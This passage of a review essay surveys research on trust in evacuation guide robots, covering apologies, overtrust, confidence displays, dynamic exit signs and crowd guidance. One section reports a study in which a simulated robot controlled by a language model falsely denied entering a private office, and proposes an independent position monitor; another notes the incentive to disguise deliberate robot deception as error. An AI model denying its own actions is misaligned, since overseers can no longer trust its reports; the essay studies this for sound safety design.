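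This makes the comparisons uneven. Everyone who saw a message and stayed in the analysis had paid attention to the robot, whereas the circuitous control group included people who had ignored it. Attentive people may be more likely to follow the robot whatever it says, which could be why even the empty bubble seemed to increase following.

The exclusions could also have inflated the timing effect. In the 2018 repeat of the experiment, the late message stayed up for as long as the robot was in view. Someone who followed the robot had many seconds to read it, while someone who turned straight towards the exit sign might barely have seen it and then failed the recall question. Excluding people who failed would then remove more of those who refused to follow the robot than of those who followed it from the late groups. If everyone dropped from the late-promise group had refused, including them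 would lower the share who followed the robot from 79% to about 46%, close to the 40% for the early promise. The actual bias was probably smaller, but measuring it would require an analysis of everyone who saw each version.

### Why a late message might work

Robinette and colleagues suggest that a promise about "this time" is stronger than one about "next time" because it concerns a decision the person is making now, while next time may never come. They also think the promise worked better than the apology because it showed an intention to do better, while the apology only acknowledged the error. Schweitzer and co-authors had found a similar pattern in people. In their investment game, players forgave a partner's honest mistake after a promise to improve, but an apology without a promise had no effect.

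The question on the screen is another possible explanation. After the early message, participants had to say whether the robot had guided them well, which prompted them to think about the detour just after the robot had apologised for it. The late message came after that question, so no such prompt followed it.

Nayyar and Wagner ran the evacuation again to test several explanations. Of 558 participants, they discarded 35 for invalid submissions and 234 for failing the recall question, so this experiment has the same weakness as the first. About 35 people remained in each condition.

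| Version | Followed after an early message | Followed after a late message |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23% | 70% |
| Shorter survey before the alarm | 33% | 58% |
| Message shown for 5 seconds | – | 68% |
| Message shown for 3 seconds | – | 53% |
| No emergency | 42% | 50% |

The standard version clearly reproduced the timing effect. Shortening the survey left less time between an early message and the decision, and between the mistake and a late message. Early messages then worked slightly better and late ones slightly worse. This pattern would fit people gradually forgetting both the apology and the error, but neither change was statistically significant.

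Nayyar and Wagner also conclude that people must read and absorb a message for it to work, because the share of participants who followed the robot fell from 70% to 53% when the message appeared for only three seconds. That fall could easily be chance. The analysis also excluded people who could not recall the message, so it could not show how a message affects someone who barely noticed it.

In the version without an emergency, participants read that they should leave the building, with no countdown on the screen, and the advantage of a late message shrank from 47 points to 8. So large a change is unlikely to be due to chance. Nayyar and Wagner had suggested that people in an emergency attend to fewer cues, so a message above the robot has more influence. This version removed both the danger and the deadline, so the comparison cannot show which of them mattered. It also suggests that an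 emergency does not simply make people more obedient, because after an early message, fewer people followed the robot with the emergency than without it.

### Explanations against a crowd

Evacuees in a real building would usually see other people leaving, and a crowd can easily influence them more than a robot does. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a robot could draw people away from a crowd by giving them a reason to follow it. The simulated robot first led each participant in a figure of eight around office cubicles. When the emergency began, animated people ran one way and the robot pointed the other way. It asked, "Excuse me, would you like to follow me", and in some conditions added a reason.

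| What the robot added | Followed |
|---|---|
| No message at all | 12% |
| Nothing after the question | 22% |
| "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

The group with no message came from an earlier experiment, so comparisons with it are less reliable than comparisons among the other four groups, which had about 60 people each. The only significant difference among those four was that the claim to know the closest exit doubled the share of people who followed the robot, compared with the bare question. With that claim, almost as many people followed the robot as followed the crowd.

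The explanation "because I am a robot" gives an evacuee no new information. Nayyar and colleagues included it because the psychologist Ellen Langer had found that people comply more with a request that only sounds as if it includes a reason. Their abstract reports that even uninformative explanations increase following, but the difference between 22% and 25% is two people. The experiment gives much better evidence that reasons that sound useful influence evacuees.

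None of these messages mentioned the detour or explained the robot's error. The robot still persuaded people by giving them a reason relevant to the choice they faced. "This exit is closer" had worked the same way in 2015.

A second experiment compared the short claim about the closest exit with a speech of several sentences, in which the robot explained that it had learned all the building's exits and could use its camera to find the nearest unblocked one. The speech did not persuade more people to follow the robot (39%, against 42% for the short claim), and it added seven and a half seconds to an evacuation that otherwise took about half a minute, so a robot that explains itself during a fire should use only one sentence.

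### Apologising for a lie

A robot might also mislead someone on purpose, for instance by exaggerating a danger to get her moving. Rogers, Webber and Howard (2023) studied apologies for such deception in *Lying About Lying*. In a driving simulation, 341 people online and 20 in a laboratory drove a dying friend to hospital. A robotic assistant warned them of police ahead and advised them to keep to the speed limit. On arrival, they learned there had been no police, and the robot gave one of five responses.

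None of the robot's responses fully restored trust. The most effective was a plain "I'm sorry" that did not admit deception, probably because it let people assume the false warning had been a technical error. For people who knew the robot had lied, an explanation of why worked best.

Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Trust violations due to error or choice*. People's opinions of a partner's ability recovered whether the partner explained a violation as an error or a choice, but their opinions of its goodwill and integrity recovered only when it explained the violation as an error. It made no difference whether the partner was a human or a robot.

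Both results give a designer who only wants to restore trust a reason to have the robot present every failure as an accident, even when it was not. The findings are also relevant to the robot's claim "This exit is closer", because the two exits were about equally far away. Nobody in the experiment checked the distances, but an evacuee who later measured the corridors might decide that the robot had lied to her, and that loss of trust would be harder to repair than one caused by a detour.

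### When the robot keeps failing

The evacuation experiments tested trust repair after the robot had guided people badly on one trip. Research on other tasks suggests that apologies, promises and explanations become less effective as errors accumulate. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes an experiment in which a robot made three errors and tried to repair trust after each. Apologies, explanations and promises ended up about equally effective, denials did worst, and nothing fully restored people's belief in the robot's ability or integrity. *When Robots Say No* (2025) points out that when errors come in quick succession, trust may not have time to recover before the next one. This would apply to a guide robot that gets lost twice in a few minutes and then a third time during the fire.

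*WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reports that, in earlier experiments, trust dropped more sharply when a robot broke a promise than when it failed after a simpler repair. The late promise won the most followers in the 2015 evacuation, but the simulation ended at the exit, so it did not show what happens when a robot promises to be a better guide "this time" and then leads people into a dead end.

People also seem to separate how they feel about a robot from how well they think it works. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a robot that apologised with its face and voice improved people's view of its communication more than their view of its competence. After one failure, 90% of participants were willing to try again, and after two, 63% were. In *Politeness cannot make up for robots' errors* (Kumar, Itzhak and colleagues, 2026), 59 young adults with engineering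 backgrounds worked with robots that were polite or strict, and correct or faulty. They preferred a strict, correct robot to a polite, faulty one. *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025) found compensation the most effective repair, but a guide robot has little with which to compensate someone it has led the wrong way in a fire.

The broadest evidence is a meta-analysis by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan, which pooled 22 studies with 3,763 participants. Hindi (2025), in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*, reports that apologies and explanations worked best, but that the overall effect of trust repair was so small, in Esterwood's words, "that it's not practically meaningful".

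That is hard to reconcile with a promise that raised following from 24% to 79%. The evacuation results may be inflated, for the reasons already given, but the two kinds of research also measure different things. In much of the wider research, people rate how trustworthy a robot is, whereas the evacuees chose once, within seconds, between two exits they knew little about. A message that shifts someone's opinion only slightly can change a close decision. Repair could therefore matter more in an evacuation than its average effect suggests, and people could follow a robot whose ability they still doubt.

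### Words and performance

A robot can also regain people's trust by doing its job properly. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, had 326 people online watch a robot arm try to put a plastic bottle in a bin. Before each video, participants bet $2 on either the robot or a coin toss. The robot never apologised or explained anything. After a failure and then two successes, people rated it higher than they had at the start. Across all conditions, 95% then bet on the robot with a confidence of at least 3 out of 5. But confidence in robots that had failed outright still averaged 0.7 points lower, on a scale from −5 to 5, than in those that had completed the first task.

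The kind of failure seemed to matter as well, though the evidence was weak after correction for multiple tests. Fumbling the bottle or freezing did the most damage. Smoothly putting the wrong object in the bin did little, and when the object was a reusable flask, 42% of viewers counted it as a success. A guide robot that drives smoothly to the wrong exit makes a similar mistake. People may not hold this against the robot, although in a fire it could be far more dangerous than stopping.

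Two successful trips are a reason to think a robot is more reliable, because reliable robots succeed more often than unreliable ones. An apology is not evidence of reliability, since an unreliable robot can apologise just as well as a reliable one.

### How repair can create overtrust

An apology changes how reliable a person thinks the robot is without making it more reliable. Suppose a detour convinces an evacuee that the robot has a 40% chance of guiding her badly. With the earlier illustrative losses of 5 for leaving alone and 20 for bad guidance, her expected loss from following the robot is 8, so she decides to leave alone. The robot then promises to guide her better this time. She lowers her estimate to 20%, which reduces her expected loss from following to 4, so following now seems better. If 40% was right all along, the promise has led her to overtrust the robot when her earlier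 decision to leave alone was sound.

Telling an evacuee "This exit is closer" can also persuade her to follow the robot without changing her opinion of its record. The claim makes the other exit look worse, so she will accept a higher chance of bad guidance. Robinette and colleagues noted that participants accepted the claim without trying to confirm it. Nayyar and colleagues later warned that explanations may lead people to trust robots too much, regardless of their content.

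Some repair messages contain information that should affect how much people trust the robot. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), a robot that had gone to the wrong room said that its cameras had been smudged and that a staff member had cleaned the lens. If true, this would be a good reason to expect better guidance. But a designer can program a robot to say this whether or not anyone has cleaned the lens, and an evacuee has no time to check.

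The risk may be greater with real robots than with simulated ones on screens. In 2015, Robinette and colleagues planned to test trust repair with a real robot next. In the staged fire, however, all 13 people whose robot had taken a circuitous route followed it without any apology, so an apology could not have increased the number who followed. If physical robots keep most of their followers after an error, persuasive messages will mainly affect the few who still refuse, some of whom will have good reasons to refuse. Two of the six people whose robot pointed into a dark room went back to the front door, but they might have followed the robot if it had told them its exit was closer.

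### The cost of abandoning a working robot

The counterargument is that refusing a good robot can also kill people. In *Robot*, a news release from the University of Michigan's School of Information, Esterwood argues that a robot able to do better after a mistake may never get the chance, so people lose its potential benefits. He was talking about robots in general, but the point is stronger in a fire, where people have only one chance to evacuate.

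A successful apology can help or harm an evacuee, depending on how reliable the robot is and what else she could do. The table compares a good robot that guides badly 10% of the time with a poor one that does so 60% of the time, keeping the loss from bad guidance at 20. Each entry is an evacuee's average gain or loss if an apology persuades her to follow the robot instead of leaving alone.

| Her alternative | Good robot | Poor robot |
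|---|---|---|
| A clear door she knows (loss of 1) | Loses 1 | Loses 11 |
| Searching for an exit (loss of 5) | Gains 3 | Loses 7 |
| Searching through smoke (loss of 15) | Gains 13 | Gains 3 |

If she knows of a clear door, she should use it rather than follow even the good robot. In thick smoke, both robots are worth following, and the apology helps whichever robot gives it. In the middle row, if every robot apologizes, the apologies do more good than harm only if more than 70% of the robots are good.

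In the 2015 simulation, refusing to follow the robot did people little harm. Of the 149 who did not follow, 126 took the nearby marked exit, and only five failed to find any way out. The experiment therefore shows that a robot can persuade people to follow it again after an error in a building where most of them didn't need its help. A better test of the case for repairing trust would block the marked exit out of sight behind a closed door and give the robot correct information about the blockage.

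The argument about lives supports trust repair for robots that are reliable enough to follow, so a robot should have to meet that standard before it apologises. It might promise to do better only after a self-test has found the fault and someone has fixed it, and claim that an exit is closer only if its map shows that it is. In a University of Michigan account of the three-error experiment, Esterwood similarly says robots should be sure they have mastered a task before they try to regain trust. A robot that cannot find the cause of its error has no grounds for a promise, and would do better to warn people that it may be unreliable.

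Robots that work in a building every day could also rely less on apologies, promises and explanations. Someone who has followed the same robot to meeting rooms fifty times knows from experience how often it gets lost, so one apology should not change her mind much. A visitor on her first day has seen only one trip and has to decide how much to trust what the robot says.

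## Robots that signal their own faults or doubts

A robot that might be leading people the wrong way could try to stop them from following it. Few researchers have worked on this. Holbrook told UC Merced that almost all research on trust in robots is about how to increase it, although people may already trust robots too much. To discourage followers at the right time, a robot must detect that it is unreliable, then warn evacuees and get them to act on the warning within seconds.

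### Wagner's project on preventing overtrust

The US National Science Foundation has given Wagner $500,000 to develop robots that "actively prevent overtrust" in emergencies. The project, "No Time to Explain", runs from June 2021 to the end of May 2027, according to Penn State's *CAREER*, the public description of the award.

Wagner planned to study how an ambiguous situation and recent experience with a robot affect trust, and to use the data to predict when someone's trust is likely to be miscalibrated. He also planned to give robots ways to detect when a person trusts them too much, and to test whether commands and explanations can correct that trust during an evacuation.

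It is harder for a robot to detect overtrust than trust. An evacuee who stays close behind the robot and never looks at an exit sign is relying on it heavily, which is fine if the robot is going the right way. To recognise overtrust, the robot also needs a good estimate of its own reliability, which it cannot get by watching the evacuee.

Nayyar and colleagues modeled evacuees' movement to predict where a person will be next, so a robot with such a model might notice when someone slows down or turns away. It could not tell from the person's path whether they were following out of trust or politeness. Neither this work nor the larger evacuation in *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior During a Robot-Guided Evacuation* was designed to make people stop following a robot.

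The project description also mentions behaviours that let a robot "assert authority". Such behaviours seem to conflict with preventing overtrust, but people who obey a robot might also obey it when it tells them not to follow it.

### Warnings and admissions

The simplest signal is a warning before anyone uses the robot. People in the simulated drone strikes received such a warning, according to UC Merced, and most still deferred to the robot. Most people at Georgia Tech also followed the robot after hearing that it had broken down.

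General warnings may fail because they apply equally to good and bad advice. An evacuee who thinks the robot is right 80% of the time and that she is right 60% of the time should still take its advice, even if she accepts that it makes mistakes. A warning that the robot's map predates the closure of the east stairs would be more useful, because she would know which advice to doubt. The drone experiments apparently had no group without a warning, so the warning may have reduced reliance somewhat without the experiments detecting it.

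Admitting a past error has a similar weakness. Most people in virtual reality followed a robot that had openly got lost, and a late apology in the online office evacuation won followers back. Evacuees may take an admission as a sign that the robot will not repeat the error. To discourage them from following, the robot would have to say what the error means for the route ahead, for instance "I got lost earlier and may be lost now." No one appears to have tested such a warning in an evacuation.

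### Displays of confidence

A robot could display its estimated probability that its direction is right, as a percentage, a bar or a coloured light. The evidence on such displays is mixed and comes mainly from people making decisions with AI systems on screens.

In *Engaging with AI* (2025), showing the system's confidence led people to agree with it more when it was right and rely on it less when it was wrong. Asking them to reflect on their own confidence made little difference. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer diagnosis, showing low confidence significantly reduced trust and agreement, but people took longer to decide. Showing high confidence raised trust slightly and made diagnoses a little less accurate, probably because people relied on the system too much.

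In other experiments, displays changed what people accepted without improving their decisions. In one, described in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones but did no better overall, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. This problem may be smaller in an evacuation, because a visitor who remembers where the front door is knows something useful even if the robot is lost.

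An evacuee may doubt her own memory, though, if the robot seems doubtful. In *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), people made 120 decisions, and their confidence in themselves drifted towards the confidence the AI displayed. Immediate feedback on their answers weakened the effect, but an evacuee gets no feedback until she reaches an exit or a dead end. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists who were less sure of their own judgement tended to rely more on the AI, although the relationship was weak. A hesitant robot could therefore undermine the self-confidence that someone needs to stop following it.

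An evacuee who sees a percentage also has to work out what to do while an alarm is sounding. With the illustrative losses used earlier, someone who sees 85% should follow the robot if they would otherwise have to search for an exit, but should use a clear door if they know of one.

Apparently none of these experiments on confidence displays set a deadline like the one an evacuee faces. Rosbach and colleagues used a countdown, but they were testing the AI's predictions rather than a display of its uncertainty. If a display of low confidence makes people stop and think, as it seems to have done in the breast cancer study, a short deadline could remove much of the benefit.

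Results from on-screen studies may also not apply to a robot in the same corridor. *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) found that people based their trust in virtual robots on how reliable the robots' alerts were, and their trust in real robots more on direct observation and physical presence. One participant noticed a slight error but mostly trusted the robots because they were "in the room, physically". A warning light that works on a screen might have less effect on an evacuee standing beside a real robot.

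### Doubt in words and movement

A robot can also express doubt while guiding someone, by saying "I think it's this way" or by slowing down at a junction. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* reports that hedged wording made people less confident in an AI's answers and less likely to accept them, but did not make people more accurate. The hedging seems to have made them less willing to accept correct answers as well as incorrect ones. People might therefore stop following a guide robot that hedged constantly, even when it was leading them to safety.

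A robot can signal doubt without words by moving hesitantly. According to *Anatomy of Uncertainty* (2026), researchers have studied hesitation more directly than any other movement as a sign of a robot's uncertainty. In one study, researchers measured how people's arms accelerated when reaching, derived a pattern of hesitation from the measurements, and programmed a robot arm to hesitate in the same way when it and a person reached for the same object. Designers of driverless cars face a similar choice between hesitation and an explicit display for pedestrians. *Uncertainty on Display* (2025) warns that information about uncertainty can add to people's mental workload and make the interaction less efficient.

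People can interpret a machine's hesitation more easily at a kerb or a table than when they are following a guide robot. A pedestrian can see the whole car and knows what she wants it to do, whereas an evacuee may think a slow robot is being careful in the smoke. If people can misread even repeated collisions with a wall, a slight pause at a junction would probably be too subtle.

### Stopping and handing over to the exit signs

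People are more likely to refuse to follow a robot when they can see the failure, as most did when the Georgia Tech robot pointed into a dark room. Most faults are harder to see, but a designer could make them visible by having the robot lower its arms, switch off its guide sign and show a large red cross. The signal would have to stay on until someone had repaired the robot, or people might assume it was working again.

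Shutting down has the best experimental support, because no participant in virtual reality went into danger after the robot shut down. But that robot shut down before leading participants anywhere. If a robot stops after leading someone through several smoky corridors, they may be unable to get back to the door they knew. A robot that detects it may be unreliable should therefore stop guiding as early as it can.

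A malfunctioning robot also has to make clear that it has stopped guiding people. Wagner warns that evacuees may delay leaving while they wait for a robot or some sign of one. People might stay beside a robot that shut down without explanation, as two did at Georgia Tech.

A better signal might be a short instruction to follow other guidance, such as "I can't guide you. Follow the exit signs." The robot can say this without knowing where it is. It also points the evacuee to the signs, which many people in the staged fire had missed. In the online office evacuation, most people who refused to follow the robot took the marked exit, so sending people to the signs can work where that exit is visible and clear. Nobody seems to have tested this instruction with a robot that had already started to lead people out.

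*When Robots Say No* offers some evidence on how people react to a refusal. In a firefighting game with 38 participants, a robot teammate declined to help immediately. Trust fell by a similar amount whether or not the robot explained why, but it recovered better after an explanation. The initial fall is useful when a guide robot is handing over to exit signs. The recovery would matter once the robot was repaired and guiding people again.

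After handing over, the robot should get out of the way. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) suggests that robots in evacuations should generally focus on not obstructing people, partly because of overtrust and legal liability. This would prevent bad guidance but also lose the benefits of good guidance. Staying out of the way makes more sense as a fallback for a robot that has detected a fault.

### How a robot could tell that it was wrong

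Some faults are easy to detect. A self-test can find a jammed wheel or a low battery. A robot could catch the kind of detour used in the experiments by comparing the distance it has driven with the shortest route on its map. If it has driven 60 metres to make a 20-metre trip, something has probably gone wrong.

An out-of-date map is a harder case, because the robot may be certain of its route until it reaches a new wall. *Anatomy of Uncertainty* distinguishes a robot that is unable to do something from one that is unsure what it is seeing. A robot can also be wrong without being unsure, and its confidence display would then reassure people when they should doubt it.

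General-purpose AI models could help a robot make sense of unexpected situations, but recent tests suggest that they cannot yet dependably judge their own conduct. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail at controlling a robot's joints directly, though they can complete real navigation tasks by supervising a pre-trained controller. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, December 2026) tested five of Anthropic's Claude models in six everyday scenarios. The models nearly always responded helpfully, honestly and harmlessly to text descriptions of the scenarios, but they often misread their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations.

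One model, Haiku 5.5, brought a knife to a toddler in 30 of 100 simulations. Another, Fable 5.1, denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected it had. The researchers designed the tests to bring out failures, so these rates do not show how often robots would fail in real homes or offices. None of the scenarios tested fire evacuation.

The two results would cause different problems for a guide robot. If its model misreads a scene, the robot cannot warn anyone because it has not detected the mistake, though better cameras or training might help. Better perception would not fix a false denial, because the model already had some indication of what had happened. Because the text scenarios gave different results, written questions alone could not establish that a guide robot would report being lost.

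A separate monitor would be safer than relying on the model's own reports. It could compare the robot's recorded position with the map and switch off the guide sign independently of the model. The position log would show whether the robot had entered the office, regardless of the model's later output. The monitor would be much less useful for hazards outside the robot, such as smoke in a stairwell, where it might depend on the same cameras as the model.

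### Seconds, smoke and noise

Even a correct warning can come too late. Oza, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *See Something, Say Something*, built a patrol robot that uses a camera and language models to judge hazards and tell people about them. It took about 12 seconds on average to produce a message, and communication with remote computers took up about 9.5 of those seconds. At an ordinary walking pace, an evacuee would cover roughly 14 metres in that time and could pass the junction where they should have turned.

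A faster model cut the delay to about 5 seconds but was worse at ambiguous cases, such as telling a toy gun from a real one. Both models are old as of late 2026, and newer ones may be faster and more accurate. A robot that depends on remote computers would still lose access to the model if the fire cut its network connection. Oza and colleagues had their robot send a prewritten, cautious alert if it had no answer within 20 seconds. A guide robot could do the same with a much shorter limit and tell people to follow the exit signs.

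The evacuee then has to notice and understand the message. Robinette and colleagues concentrated on visual signals because spoken instructions may be hard to hear in a noisy emergency. But smoke can hide visual signals, and people misunderstood some of them even in clear air. A robot would probably need to combine a few loud words with a large change in its lights or arms.

A guide robot has no time to describe its doubts in detail during an evacuation. Nayyar and colleagues point out that emergency staff learn to avoid conversation because it slows an evacuation and makes people less likely to comply.

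### Missed faults and false warnings

A monitor that warns at the slightest doubt will catch more faults, but it will also turn people away from robots that are guiding correctly. The table below shows this trade-off with illustrative numbers. Suppose 1,000 evacuees each meet a guide robot, and 100 of the robots are about to guide badly. Following a good robot causes no loss, and following a bad one causes a loss of 20. Everyone who sees a warning leaves without the robot, and everyone else follows it. The last three columns give the total loss when each person who leaves without a robot incurs a loss of 1 (a clear, known door), 5 (searching for an exit) or 15 (searching through smoke).

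| How often the monitor warns | Bad robots that warn | Good robots that warn | Clear door | Searching | Searching in smoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Rarely | 50 of 100 | 18 of 900 | 1,068 | 1,340 | 2,020 |
| Sometimes | 80 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 570 | 1,250 | 2,950 |
| Often | 95 of 100 | 360 of 900 | 555 | 2,375 | 6,925 |

If people have to search for an exit, the monitor that sometimes warns does best. It misses 20 bad robots, for a loss of 400, and sends 170 people off alone, for a loss of 850. The monitor that often warns catches almost every bad robot but does more harm than having no monitor, because only 95 of its 455 warnings (21%) are correct. At these losses, an evacuee should abandon the robot only if it is more than 25% likely to be wrong.

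People may not respond as assumed, especially if they have seen false warnings before. If half of those who see a warning from the middle monitor ignore it, the total loss rises from 1,250 to 1,625. If one in ten people whose robot gives no warning also leaves without the robot, because the warnings have made them suspicious of guide robots in general, the loss rises by another 375 to 2,000, the same as with no monitor. Oza and colleagues try to limit this effect by including a penalty for repeated alerts when their robot chooses what to say.

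The best setting also depends on the evacuee's alternative. If she is beside a clear door she knows, a false warning does so little harm that the monitor should warn often. In thick smoke, all three monitors make things worse, because a warning is worth obeying only if the robot is more than 75% likely to be wrong. Even the monitor that rarely warns is correct in only 50 of 68 warnings, or about 74%. A robot would therefore need stronger evidence of a fault before leaving someone in smoke than before sending her back to a clear front door, but smoke also obscures its cameras, which makes that evidence harder to get.

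## Dynamic exit signs and guide robots for crowds

In a real fire, a guidance system would have to direct hundreds of people at once along routes that may become unsafe while they are walking. To do this, engineers are developing dynamic exit signs, whose displays change with conditions, and teams of guide robots. The signs are much closer to widespread use.

### From smoke detector to sign

A European Commission project called GETAWAY built and tested a complete dynamic sign system between 2011 and 2014. Galea, Xie and colleagues describe it in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of an Improved Active Dynamic Signage System*. Detectors report smoke, heat and toxic gases, and software counts people in the security camera footage. A program then searches a library of pre-simulated fires for the closest match to the detector readings. Next it simulates a set of prepared evacuation plans and ranks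 them by factors such as expected deaths and injuries, walking distance and time. A human controller picks a plan, and the signs display it.

Each sign looks like an ordinary green exit sign until the alarm sounds. Then either its arrow starts to flash and run towards the exit, or a large red cross lights up over the sign to show that the route is closed. The signs are one of five subsystems that the GETAWAY project lists. The other four help determine what the signs should show, so a sign that works properly can still display a bad route.

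The fire library could cause errors, because the closest match may still be a poor one. The "stay put" advice at Grenfell Tower assumed that a fire in one flat would not spread to others. A library built on that assumption would not have included any fire like the one that happened.

A newer approach forecasts how the fire will develop. NIST's *New AI Model Shows How to Evacuate for Fires*, from June 2026, describes Safe Step, a model that learned by trial and error in simulated fires to look for the route with the smallest total dose of toxic gas. In a real building, it would update its advice from live sensor readings. A shortest-path program might send someone across a hallway while the smoke is still thin, even if the exit will become deadly before they reach it. Safe Step can direct them to a more distant exit from the start.

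Fang, Tam and colleagues (2025) report in *Development of a Tenability-based Path Planning Model for Building Fire Evacuations* that Safe Step's route reduced gas exposure by about 62% in one test case, compared with a standard shortest-path algorithm. In another case, Safe Step found a usable route where the standard algorithm failed. So far it handles only single-storey floor plans and doesn't include interactions between evacuees. If signs sent 300 people to the same exit, those at the back of the queue could breathe in much more gas than the model predicted.

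### Who notices a sign, and who obeys it

Galea, Xie and Lawrence (2014), in *Experimental and Survey Studies on the Effectiveness of Dynamic Signage Systems*, tested flashing signs on 53 people who did not know the building. Each person set off alone, wearing a head-mounted camera, and had been told to leave quickly when the alarm sounded, but not about the signs. At a junction between two similar corridors, a sign straight ahead pointed left. It was noticed by 41 people (77%), who all went left. The 12 who missed it split evenly between left and right, and took 5.7 seconds on average to choose, compared with 1.8 seconds for those who saw it.

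In an earlier experiment at the same junction, only 38% of people noticed an ordinary sign, though everyone who noticed it obeyed. Galea told CFPA Europe that the problem is often that people don't notice a sign, rather than that they don't understand it. This makes it less surprising that so many people in Georgia Tech's staged fire missed the exit sign. Most people overlooked a sign directly in front of them in an empty corridor, and even more may overlook one while a robot is waving lit arms.

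Flashing didn't solve the problem everywhere. At the end of one corridor, the sign hung over a side door, and only 24 of 47 people noticed it. Three of those 24 took the door straight ahead anyway.

The researchers also surveyed people online about how to show that an exit is closed. A large red cross over the whole sign worked best, with 93% of respondents interpreting it correctly. Only 59% understood a cross over just the running figure, which some took to mean that they shouldn't run.

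For a larger test, Galea and colleagues took volunteers to a railway station near Barcelona and spread them along a platform with four exits. There was no smoke, and staff did not help. With ordinary signs and an announcement telling people to use their nearest exit, 99% did so. In the later trials, the signs directed everyone to one exit at the end of the platform. The table covers only people who started closer to another exit.

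| What the signs showed | Announcement | Went to the indicated exit |
|---|---|---|
| A cross or an arrow | Leave by the nearest exit | 43% |
| A cross, plus an arrow to the open exit | Leave by the nearest exit | 49% |
| A cross, plus an arrow to the open exit | Leave immediately | 58% |
| The same, with everyone starting at the far end | Leave immediately | 66% |

In the first of these trials, some people beside a crossed-out exit could not see which exit was open, so they used the closed one. The announcement also contradicted the signs. Correcting each problem seems to have helped, but the evidence is weak in both cases. The rise from 49% to 58% is ten people out of 109 and could easily be due to chance, especially as people on a platform may copy one another.

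Even the best arrangement failed to redirect a third of people, and 22% of respondents said its combination of cross and arrow confused them. Galea and colleagues recommend keeping the signs as simple as possible.

In the last trial, 64 people had to pass three crossed-out exits, one of them a lift, to reach the open one. Twenty-two left by the first crossed-out exit. The other 42 walked past all three, although the fire that supposedly closed them was imaginary. This was not overtrust, because they had no reason to doubt the signs, but a faulty system would probably have led just as many people past usable exits.

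### Pointing, leading and handing over

A robot can go to people who have not noticed a sign or have not started to leave. Wagner describes three ways it could then guide them: directing them from a fixed spot like a traffic officer, handing them off along a chain of robots that each point to the next, or shepherding them all the way to the exit.

Hand-offs from one robot to the next suit open places such as sports venues, where people can see the next robot. They may not be able to see it in smoke or in a hotel with short, winding corridors. Hand-offs may also suit earthquakes, since each robot has only a short distance to travel over damaged floors. But if the safe exit changes, people who are between two robots may have to turn back, which could confuse them. A shepherding robot stays with its group, so it can explain the change and match their pace, but it has to return for the next group.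 Wagner suggests using hand-offs until most people are out, then sending robots to find and lead the stragglers.

Robots can direct people only if people understand their signals. The Georgia Tech tests compared six robots, each giving four instructions from near and far. One robot had no special way of signalling, and the others used fixed signs, changing displays, arms or combinations of these. People understood the best design 75.8% of the time. At that rate, only 44% would understand all three robots in a chain, if understanding one didn't affect the chance of understanding the next. Some people would recover from a mistake, but a longer chain gives them more chances to make one.

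Nayyar and Wagner compared shepherding with hand-offs in *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*. Their 480 online participants followed a simulated robot to a meeting room, either directly or after a figure-of-eight detour. When an emergency began, they had 40 seconds to reach one of two exits, both out of sight and equally far away. In half the conditions, a crowd of animated people ran towards the exit the robot did not recommend. Each figure in the table is the share of about 60 people who followed the robot's guidance.

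| Guidance | No crowd | Crowd going the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Shepherding, no earlier mistake | 75% | 45% |
| Shepherding after a mistake | 60% | 12% |
| Hand-offs, no earlier mistake | 27% | 2% |
| Hand-offs after a mistake | 19% | 3% |

Far more people followed shepherding than hand-offs, except when the robot had made a mistake and a crowd was going the other way. In that case, few people followed either.

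The earlier mistake reduced the share of participants who followed the shepherding robot by 15 percentage points without a crowd and by 33 with one. The difference between these drops falls just short of statistical significance, but people would plausibly abandon an unreliable guide more readily when they have someone else to follow. Participants in Georgia Tech's staged fire had nobody else to follow, so a faulty robot in a busy building might lose more followers than the robot there did, although the crowd could also be wrong.

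Hand-offs would probably work better in a real building than they did online, since far more people followed the robots in Penn State's physical evacuations.

### People who do not cooperate

Some evacuees understand a robot but have something else to do first. Hu, Ryu and colleagues (2023), in *Nudging or Waiting?*, gave 20 people three minutes to escape from a simulated smoky school. On the way they could collect items for a cash bonus, which they lost if they didn't get out in time. A "nudging" robot kept moving towards the exit and came back only when it lost sight of the person. A "waiting" robot stayed close until the person told it to start the evacuation. Each participant used one robot in the first round and the other in the second.

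In the first round, two of the 20 people escaped. Those with the nudging robot ended up closer to the exit and rated their robot as more helpful and trustworthy than those with the other robot did. In the second round, 17 escaped, and the nudging robot no longer had an advantage. The first round is the better guide to real fires, because people rarely get a second attempt, but it had only ten people per robot.

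The participants also explained why they had sometimes ignored the robots. Thirteen sensibly stopped following once they could see the exit. Nine said the robot got in their way or moved too slowly, and eight doubted its guidance, for instance because the route seemed too long. Only three mentioned putting the items first. To get more people to follow it, a robot may therefore need to move faster and explain its route better, rather than become more forceful.

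In *PA-SaR*, Dimša, Grouev and colleagues (2026) simulated robot teams that search for victims and guide them out. Robots that adapted their guidance to each victim's responses rescued more people than robots that led continuously, but the researchers detected no increase in the victims' trust and no fall in deaths. These victims were also simulated, so the results depend on how closely their behavior matches that of real frightened people.

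### Robots that keep clear

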